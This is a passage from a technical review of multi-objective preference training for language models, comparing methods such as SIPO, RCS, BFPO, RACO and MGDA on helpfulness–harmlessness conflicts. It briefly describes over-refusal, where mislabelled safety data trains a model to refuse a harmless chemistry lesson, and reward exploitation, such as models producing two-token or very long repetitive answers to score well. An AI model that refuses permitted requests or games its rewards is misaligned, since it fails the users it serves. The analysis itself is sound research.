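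Two further tests suggest that removing conflicts contributed to this. When Li and colleagues continued training on the original labels instead, they got the worst results of all the variants they tried. When they applied SIPO to data without conflicts, it did not improve results and sometimes did worse than the untrained combination. If the new answers had helped only because they were better written, they should have helped on that data too.

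But the new answers did not always beat the originals. On BeaverTails, they scored far higher on average for harmlessness than the originals labelled harmless, but about 0.4 points lower for helpfulness than the originals labelled helpful. The filter relies on the DPO models' own scores, whose formula omits the reference model, so the scores partly measure how readily a model would produce an answer. There may also be no better answer to find. If annotators count accurate instructions for making the gas as helpful, no safe answer can beat A on helpfulness.

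### Choosing pairs on which the objectives agree

Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one on every objective. To test whether this matters, they trained a Llama 3 model first for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, then for helpfulness on three versions of the UltraFeedback pairs. They measured harmlessness as the share of answers to dangerous requests in AdvBench that a safety classifier accepted, and helpfulness as the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to that of the model before any DPO, which scores 50% by definition.

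| Helpfulness pairs in the second stage | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness stage only) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Using only consistent pairs prevented the loss of harmlessness but also removed about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness. The resulting model was still less helpful than the one before DPO. Much of what a model learns about helpfulness from UltraFeedback seems to come from the pairs that the filter removes.

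Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) is designed to avoid this loss by creating more pairs to choose from. For each helpfulness prompt, it generates eight new answers and adds the two originals. It scores all ten for helpfulness and harmlessness, by default using DPO models as implicit reward models. Among the pairs in which one answer scores higher on both objectives, it selects the one with the largest gap in helpfulness. Every prompt had at least one suitable pair, but when truthfulness was added as a third objective, 30 prompts had none.

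The table compares RCS with other data for the second stage, again using UltraFeedback.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| Harmlessness, then original helpfulness pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% | 64.4% |
| Harmlessness, then both sets of pairs mixed | 76.5% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
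| Harmlessness, then pairs chosen by average score | 74.6% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| Harmlessness, then RCS pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

Xu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 13.37%. This is the difference in percentage points, in the last column, between RCS (77.78) and sequential training on the original helpfulness pairs (64.41). RCS's advantage over mixing the two sets of pairs is 7.7 points. On HelpSteer2, RCS scored 7.8 points higher than the original pairs and 5.8 higher than mixing. RCS also remained about six points below each single-objective model on that model's own objective, so it reduced the interference without removing it.

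Consistency accounts for only part of the gain, because RCS also trains on new answers. Xu and colleagues separated the two effects on HelpSteer2 by generating the same kind of answers without requiring that the chosen one also be less harmful. The average rose from 65.7 to 69.8, compared with 73.5 for full RCS, so new answers with a large gap in helpfulness contributed about half of the improvement. Adding the requirement improved the average further by raising harmlessness 14 points, but it also lowered helpfulness by 7.

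The effect lasted through a third stage, which trained for truthfulness. After that stage, a model trained on RCS pairs in both later stages gave harmless answers 86% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on the original pairs. The RCS model was also more helpful, and the two were equally truthful.

### Evidence that conflicts can help

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion about filtering. They study how to spend a limited labelling budget, and treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question. A labeller can therefore judge whether A or B is more harmless without also judging which is more helpful.

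The method, OGC-DPO, keeps a small model for each objective that predicts the label before anyone provides it. It prefers questions on which this prediction differs most from the current preference of the model in training, and which cover something new for that objective:

priority = |model's preference for A − predicted preference for A| × novelty

For the pair about toxic gas, the predicted preference for A is 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. If the model's preference is 0.5, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3. Training can reduce either difference, but their sum can't fall below 0.7, so at least one is always 0.35 or more. On a pair where the objectives agree, both can shrink to zero. The method therefore tends to select conflicting pairs, although it doesn't check for conflict. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs it selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback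 and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

These shares are higher than those in the first table, partly because of this tendency and partly because there are more objectives. Vu and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if any two objectives disagree, and five unrelated objectives would all agree on only one pair in 16.

They ran the method on these three datasets with three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Each run had six rounds of 300 labels. They then repeated the runs with the same number of labels but no conflicting pairs. The average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For two of the models, the drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF.

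Nine results in the same direction are hard to dismiss, but excluding pairs also leaves the method fewer to choose from. On HelpSteer, the filter removed most of the pairs that the method would have selected. A control that excluded the same number of pairs, regardless of whether the objectives disagreed on them, would show how much of the drop comes from having less choice. The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the results. In addition, an average over objectives can rise while the score on one of them falls.

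### What training on agreed pairs leaves out

A synthetic test shows more exactly what a filter for agreement does. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, replace prompts and answers with numbers between 0 and 1, so that they can calculate the true Pareto front. In their first setting, the rewards for answer y to prompt x are

r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y²

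The first reward is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0. Both rewards are higher at 0.25 than at any larger y. Between 0 and 0.25 the objectives disagree, because increasing y raises the first reward and lowers the second, and every answer in that range is a reasonable compromise.

Agnihotri and colleagues drew noisy Bradley-Terry labels for each of two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and trained with DPO on four kinds of data: the labels for r₁, the labels for r₂, only the pairs on which the two labels agreed, and labels for a weighted sum of the rewards. All four missed large parts of the Pareto front. Choosing the answer with the highest r₁ among those that keep r₂ above a set minimum came close to the front, and their method builds on this idea.

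The result for agreed pairs follows from a short calculation. In the earlier example, helpfulness labellers prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and harmlessness labellers prefer A 20% of the time. If the labels are independent, both favour A with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and both favour B with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When the labels agree, they therefore favour A 69% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.81. This equals the sum of the two reward differences, 2.20 and −1.39. Pooling all the labels gives a margin of only 0.20.

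So with independent, noisy labels, training on agreed pairs means training on the sum of the two rewards. In the first synthetic setting, that sum is highest at y ≈ 0.15, and the model learns to favour this one compromise out of all those between 0 and 0.25. In the second setting, the outcome is more extreme:

r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x) / (1 + y))

Here r₁ always rises with y and r₂ always falls, so the objectives disagree about every pair, and their labels agree only when one label is wrong. The sum is highest at y = 1, which is the best answer for the first objective and the worst for the second. Changing the weights doesn't give a compromise, because every weighted sum is highest at one end of the range.

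Failing to reach most of the Pareto front matters to a developer who wants to offer users a choice of trade-offs. It matters much less to one who will release a single model, since each DPO run produces only one trade-off. But real labels are often less noisy than this. If every helpfulness annotator preferred the instructions for making toxic gas and every harmlessness annotator preferred the refusal, the filter would remove every label for that pair, and the model would have to learn from other pairs when to refuse.

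### Pooled labels and separate labels

How the conflicting labels enter training helps to reconcile these results. A harmlessness label that favours the refusal is useful evidence about harmlessness, and it becomes contradictory only if a team adds the opposite helpfulness label for the same pair and removes the record of which objective each label serves. Vu and colleagues' method keeps that record. It can request only the harmlessness label for a pair, and it calculates a separate DPO loss for each objective before combining the updates.

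However, Li and colleagues also trained on each objective separately in DPO soups, and conflicts still hurt once they merged the models. A single final model can't satisfy both labels, no matter how the team organises the training. Separate labels do let the team set the balance deliberately, collect labels where they are most informative, or write a third answer.

The two studies also cannot be compared directly. Li and colleagues used every pair for both objectives and raised the share of conflicts as high as 90%, while Vu and colleagues selected each label individually and compared data with some conflicts to data with none. Neither study trained both a pooled model and a model with separate losses on the same conflicting labels, a comparison that would isolate the effect of pooling.

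### Putting safety first

Another way to handle a conflicting pair is to decide in advance which objective takes priority. SafeDPO does this by swapping the two answers before training if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO) ranks answers on four levels, with safe and helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful answers of little use, and detailed harmful answers last.

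BFPO needs to know which answer is more helpful and whether each one is safe. From these it calculates a target for the gap between the more helpful answer and the less helpful one:

target = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful answer is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful answer is safe)

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
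| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 |

Training moves the model's log-ratio for the pair towards this target divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. An optional constant shifts all four values, so that pairs with two unsafe answers also get a non-zero target. The toxic-gas pair falls in the last row, so the model learns to favour the refusal. If both answers are safe, the model learns to favour the more helpful one, which it could not learn from Lou and colleagues' mixed labels.

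*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* reports that this method improved the harmlessness of open models by 15% with a public dataset while preserving their helpfulness. Each pair now has one target because the designers decided how to resolve the contradiction. The target of −0.5 reflects their judgement of how much better or worse a refusal is than a dangerous answer, and the data can't show whether users would agree. The method also depends on correct safety labels. If a classifier marks a harmless chemistry lesson as unsafe, BFPO trains the model to refuse to give it.

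### Predicting conflict before training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict which objectives a single model can improve on together. The first is the conflict rate in the preference data. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores when the reward model ArmoRM rates the starting model's answers to 400 prompts. They then trained models with Multi-Objective DPO at several weightings, always with helpfulness as one of the objectives.

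| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Did both objectives improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% | At every weighting |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% | At every weighting |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.10 | 20.2% | At two of five |
| HelpSteer verbosity | −0.16 | 22.6% | At one |
| HelpSteer brevity | 0.16 | 77.4% | At none |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% | At none |
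| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.88 | 16.4% | At none |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% | At none |

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the outcome well, though there were only five settings, all from one dataset. On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but the second objective got worse at every weighting.

The models trained on UltraFeedback had learned to write very long, repetitive answers, in some cases averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a penalty for repetition, the average length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The scores for HelpSteer barely changed. At least part of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback therefore came from the way the models generated text. ArmoRM scored both versions, so it isn't clear whether the new answers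 were better or whether ArmoRM simply gives repetitive text lower scores.

They also trained the reward model for the second objective on conflicting pairs only. This changed the results but did not reliably turn compatible objectives into competing ones. The conflicting subsets differed in size and content, so the comparison is weak evidence of what caused the changes.

Lee, Cho and Park's *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared the agreement between two reward models with the trade-off between their objectives after training. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and trained one model to follow a weighting stated in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. For summaries, the reward models for overall quality and for faithfulness to the source gave almost independent scores. The trained model showed little trade-off, because at many weightings it did worse on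 both objectives than at some other weighting.

If the scores on two objectives are independent, the objectives conflict on about 50% of pairs, which is close to the rate in BeaverTails. Yet training on BeaverTails did produce a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model trained by Lee and colleagues gave a list when told to be fully helpful and refused when told to be fully harmless. A conflict rate near 50% can therefore occur with or without a trade-off. The rate measures how often the objectives disagree about answers already in the dataset, whereas the trade-off depends on whether the model can write an answer that does well on both.

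## Opposing gradients and shared weights

Two objectives can interfere even if their preference pairs share no answers, because both train the same weights. If training on helpfulness pairs raises a weight and training on harmlessness pairs lowers it, each may undo some of what the model has just learned from the other. Researchers call this gradient conflict, and several training methods are designed to correct it.

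Suppose a model has only two weights, and at some point in training the gradient of the helpfulness loss is (4, 0) and the gradient of the harmlessness loss is (−1, 1). A small step changes a loss by roughly the dot product of the step and that loss's gradient. The dot product of the two gradients is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Because this is negative, the gradients conflict, meaning that a small gradient descent step on either loss raises the other. The cosine between the gradients is −0.71.

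Joint training adds the two gradients, which gives (3, 1), and moves the weights the opposite way. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change by (−0.03, −0.01):

change in helpfulness loss = 4 × (−0.03) + 0 × (−0.01) = −0.12

change in harmlessness loss = (−1) × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.01) = +0.02

The total loss falls by 0.10, but the harmlessness loss rises. This happens because the gradients conflict and because the helpfulness gradient is nearly three times as long as the other (4 against 1.4). With gradients of equal length, a small step along the sum never raises either loss. In general, it raises the loss with the shorter gradient only if

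length of longer gradient × (−cosine) > length of shorter gradient

The most negative average cosine that Bhandari and colleagues measured was −0.007. At that value, one gradient would have to be more than 140 times as long as the other.

### Choosing a step that helps both objectives

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) replaces the sum with a weighted average, and at every step it chooses the weights that make this average as short as possible. In the example, the weights are 0.23 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, and both losses fall by the same small amount. But MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients, which usually come from objectives the model has almost learned. Training can therefore stall while the model still has much to learn on the other objective.

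*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) tries to correct this by dividing each gradient by its objective's current loss before choosing the weights. An objective with little loss left then gets less weight than it would under MGDA. The method applies these weights to the original gradients.

This last step removes MGDA's guarantee that neither loss rises. If the helpfulness loss in the example is 0.6 and the harmlessness loss is 0.3, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60, and the harmlessness loss rises slightly. But at the start of DPO, every objective has the same loss of 0.693, so dividing by it leaves the method identical to MGDA.

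Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, let the developer set the weights. Their method, RACO, starts from the ordinary weighted gradient and adds a limited correction:

1. It calculates the DPO gradient for each objective and averages them using the developer's weights.
2. It finds the mixture of gradients that, when added to this average, most helps whichever objective would improve least.
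3. It caps each objective's share of the mixture at the developer's weight for that objective.
4. It rescales the capped mixture to c times the length of the average gradient, where c is a setting below 1, and adds it.

The first, second and fourth steps follow an earlier method, conflict-averse gradient descent. The cap is new and stops the correction from favouring an objective that the developer considers minor. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 but the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, capping gives 0.3 and 0.2. This raises the main objective's share of the correction from 30% to 60%.

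The table applies each method to the two-weight example, again with a step size of 0.01. RACO uses equal developer weights here.

| Method | Final weight on helpfulness gradient | Final weight on harmlessness gradient | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.060 | +0.010 |
| MGDA | 0.23 | 0.77 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.040 | +0.004 |
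| RACO, c = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.042 | +0.001 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.39 | −0.024 | −0.008 |

None of these methods can resolve a true disagreement about one pair. In the earlier example, helpfulness labellers preferred answer A 90% of the time and harmlessness labellers 20% of the time. Raising the margin from zero helps one objective and hurts the other, so MGDA leaves it at zero. RACO raises it to 0.20, as pooled DPO would. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that the ordinary weighted loss has zero gradient wherever RACO converges. RACO may reach a better such point than weighted DPO, or reach one sooner, but it does not change which points count as solutions. Their proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

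### Results against weighted DPO

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion), on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the highest-scoring UltraFeedback answer to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Instruction-following | Honesty | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
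|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, start | 4.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma, equally weighted DPO | 5.9 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | 6.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, start | −57.4 | −45.2 | −61.4 | −54.9 |
| Qwen, equally weighted DPO | −53.4 | −44.5 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled | −52.0 | −43.7 | −57.1 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equally weighted DPO on all four objectives with both models, but by only 0.3 to 1.4 points. The researchers tested for significance only against the starting model. On Gemma, equally weighted DPO's 1.4-point gain in helpfulness over the starting model was not significant, so a 0.3-point lead over equally weighted DPO is unlikely to be significant either.

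The experiment also gave the method little conflict to correct, because it had no harmlessness objective and UltraFeedback's four scores tend to agree. Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their high β of 0.5 may have reduced conflict by pulling every objective towards the reference model. They do not report how often the gradients opposed each other.

Chen and colleagues chose objectives that conflict more. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using preferences for quality, as judged by people, and conciseness, where the shorter summary is always preferred. The two labels disagreed on 60% of about 93,000 pairs. When the weights were unequal, weighted DPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other. RACO improved both, and gave the best combinations of the two scores on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B.

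Each objective's score for this task is the average probability that the model prefers the summary labelled better for that objective. When the labels disagree on a pair, the two probabilities add up to 1, so one objective gains what the other loses. Both averages can rise only if the model improves on the pairs where quality and conciseness agree, so RACO's advantage here must come partly from learning those pairs better. When the two gradients are the same, RACO makes the step 1 + c times as long, so a higher effective learning rate could explain some of the advantage, unless the optimiser rescales the steps.

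On BeaverTails, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, RACO again offered better trade-offs. At high harmlessness weights, it was slightly less harmless than the other methods but much more helpful. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, also judged RACO's answers against those of weighted DPO and of AMoPO, a method that adjusts the weights during training. At equal weights, RACO won 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the competing method. These percentages are all consistent with 166 comparisons each, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so several results are indistinguishable from a tie.

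Neither comparison measures interference, because neither includes a model trained on one objective alone. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained only joint models, and Chen and colleagues compared models with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, all of which learned from both objectives. If RACO beats weighted DPO, the reason may be that it recovers part of what joint training lost, or that it is a better way to train on any data.

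### How much the objectives overlap

Shared weights matter less if each objective changes a different part of the network. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO tends to work this way. They analyse a linearised version of DPO, which assumes that training moves the weights so little that each margin changes in proportion:

margin of a pair ≈ feature vector of the pair · change in the weights

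The feature vector is β times the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. It depends only on the model before training.

Each DPO update adds these vectors to the weights, multiplied by σ(−margin). The multiplier falls to 0.007 when a pair's margin reaches 5, so easy pairs soon contribute little, while difficult ones keep adding to the total. If some change in the weights would give every pair a positive margin, and training continues indefinitely, the direction of the overall change depends only on the pairs with the smallest margins. For 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Sasaki and Sato calculate that at most 14 affect this direction in the smallest GPT-2 and at most 11 in the next size up.

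A few pairs dominate only after several passes through the data. After one pass, the top tenth of pairs had contributed 11% to 12% of the total multiplier in all four models tested, close to the 10% expected from an even split. Their share reached 44% to 52% after three passes in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 40% to 44% after a thousand passes in the GPT-2 models. Bhandari and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained for a single pass, so nearly all their pairs probably still influenced training.

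The feature vectors are also sparse. The chosen and rejected answers often begin with the same words, and the gradients for those words cancel. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, 91% to 95% of the entries in a typical DPO feature vector were close to zero. For supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen answer, the figure was 4% to 20%.

Sasaki and Sato measured interference by multiplying the direction of the weight change after training on one objective by the average feature vector of another. They did this only for GPT-2, with 100 pairs per dataset.

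| Objectives | Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpfulness and harmlessness | 124 million | 9.12 | 0.258 | 35 times |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness and harmlessness | 355 million | 3.22 | 0.191 | 17 times |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness and UltraFeedback | 124 million | 21.2 | 1.91 | 11 times |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness and UltraFeedback | 355 million | 19.8 | 0.852 | 23 times |

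These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Unlike a cosine, the product also shrinks when the feature vectors are shorter, and DPO's vectors include the factor β. At β = 0.1, that factor alone would make the product ten times smaller. The difference is still clear in the overlap between the most active 1% of weights for each objective, which vector length doesn't affect. That overlap was 11% to 25% for DPO and 49% to 68% for fine-tuning.

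The products in the table are also positive. If these are signed values, training on one objective slightly raised the other's average margin, which is positive transfer. Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite on HH-RLHF with a much larger model.

Merging models trained on different objectives gives a more direct test. Sasaki and Sato trained the larger GPT-2 model separately on helpfulness and harmlessness, then added the two weight changes. With DPO, the helpfulness score fell from 0.668 to 0.641 and the harmlessness score from 0.645 to 0.619. With supervised fine-tuning, the drops were about four times as large, at 0.110 and 0.102. Merging helpfulness with UltraFeedback lowered the DPO scores by 0.036 and 0.014. For each target objective, they separately chose how strongly to apply the combined changes, so the scores of a single merged model might fall further.

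The cancellation of shared words should occur in any DPO run, and measurements on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. Sasaki and Sato warn that the cancellation may weaken when the two answers have little in common, as when one refuses and the other gives detailed instructions, and that the linear approximation may fail when large models are trained. Many harmlessness pairs differ this much. The interference and merging results come from GPT-2 models, which are far smaller than current models.

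The analysis also doesn't cover every pooled dataset, because it assumes that some change in the weights can give every pair a positive margin. This is impossible if two objectives label the same pair in opposite ways. Sasaki and Sato studied models trained separately and then merged, so low interference in their experiments doesn't establish that a joint run would have the same advantage.

### Why an objective can fall while the total rises

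In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared single-objective with joint training, but they used reinforcement learning, not DPO. They calculated almost all the rewards with simple rules. In the main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with three rewards: one each for a correct answer, a clear layout and a response shorter than the running average.

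| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 89.3% | 59.7% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 94.8% | 0.7% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 113 |

Joint training lowered this model's accuracy by nearly 18 points but improved its clarity. The jointly trained model's accuracy rose to about 50% early on, then fell as its answers became shorter.

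Lu and Jiang explain such losses with a formula for one small training step:

change in an objective's average reward ≈ step size × covariance of that reward with the weighted total

The covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives to the same prompt. It is positive if answers with a high total also tend to score well on the objective. Suppose half of a model's answers to a problem are long, correct and unclear, and half are short, wrong and clear. With equal weights, a long answer has a total of 1/3, for accuracy, and a short one has 2/3, for clarity and conciseness. The covariance between accuracy and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.083. Training makes short answers more common, so the average total rises and accuracy falls.

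The formula fits one of their other experiments fairly well. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly while instruction-following improved. Helpfulness was measured only as a word count, capped at 150 words, so it was bound to conflict with conciseness. But the formula doesn't explain the main result. The covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of the mathematics prompts, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the fact that the formula describes only a single step.

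The effect also depended heavily on the model. The experiments covered ten training methods on each of three small models, and a run counted as interference if one objective fell well below its own peak while another improved. Of the 19 such runs, 18 used the two Qwen2.5 models. The third model, a Qwen3 of similar size, usually improved on all three objectives. In the proposed theory, training can stall at solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially if a model rarely produces the best answer, but calculating the theory's quantities for a modern language model would take too much computation.

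This kind of loss could be less severe with DPO. The conciseness reward compares each response with earlier ones, so as responses shrink, the model has to write even shorter ones to earn it. A DPO pair stays the same throughout training and has less influence once the model has learned it.

### What the corrections correct

Opposing gradients don't seem to be the main reason for the losses in either kind of training. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between their objectives' gradients were mostly zero or above and moved towards zero during training. Yet accuracy fell, and it fell further with MGDA, which is designed to avoid steps that hurt any objective. On the Qwen2.5 base model, accuracy fell 42 points from its peak under MGDA and 14 points under equal weights.

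If gradients are nearly at right angles, conflict-averse methods may mostly be correcting for chance differences between small batches. Such corrections slow training without protecting either objective. Chen and colleagues cite noisy gradient directions as one reason for capping the correction.

These methods can still help if one objective has much larger gradients than another. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter problem in which both losses have the same best point but one is far steeper. Training with equal weights on the two losses reduces the steep one first and takes 1,201 steps to reach the best point, while MGDA-Decoupled takes 265. A developer who compared the methods after 300 steps would see equal weighting do worse, but more training would remove the difference. Real DPO runs often stop after one pass through the data, when the model may still have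 a lot to learn on an objective with weak gradients.

GroupDRO gives more weight to objectives with higher losses, without comparing gradient directions. It finished within 1.3 points of MGDA-Decoupled on every objective for both models, and ahead of it on honesty for Gemma. The language-model results therefore offer little evidence that correcting gradient directions matters.

DPO also does some rebalancing, because a pair's multiplier shrinks as its margin grows. In Bhandari and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF runs, the multiplier is less than one in a million at the average harmlessness margin, about 14, compared with 0.35 at the average helpfulness margin. In a joint run, the harmlessness pairs would presumably dominate the early updates, and the helpfulness pairs most of the later ones. Whether those later updates can repair any early damage to helpfulness depends on how many remain.

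### Stating the weights in the prompt

Every method so far produces a model with one fixed balance between the objectives. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a single model to follow weights stated in its prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, adds a set of weights to each training prompt and has the model write new answers. Reward models score the answers on each objective, and DPO treats the answer with the highest weighted total as chosen.

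For the pair with reward differences of 2.20 in favour of A for helpfulness and 1.39 in favour of B for harmlessness, the weighted total favours A by 1.48 when the helpfulness weight is 0.8 and B by 0.67 when it is 0.2. The preferred answer changes at a weight of about 0.39. Pooled DPO must fit both objectives with one margin, but here the prompt states the weights, so the model can learn a different margin for each weighting.

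Gupta and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods on two standard benchmarks. Lee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model works on the same principle. Stating the weights removes the contradiction between the labels, but all the weight settings still share one network. Researchers could test whether the settings interfere with each other by giving helpfulness a weight of 1 and comparing the answers with those of a model trained on helpfulness alone.
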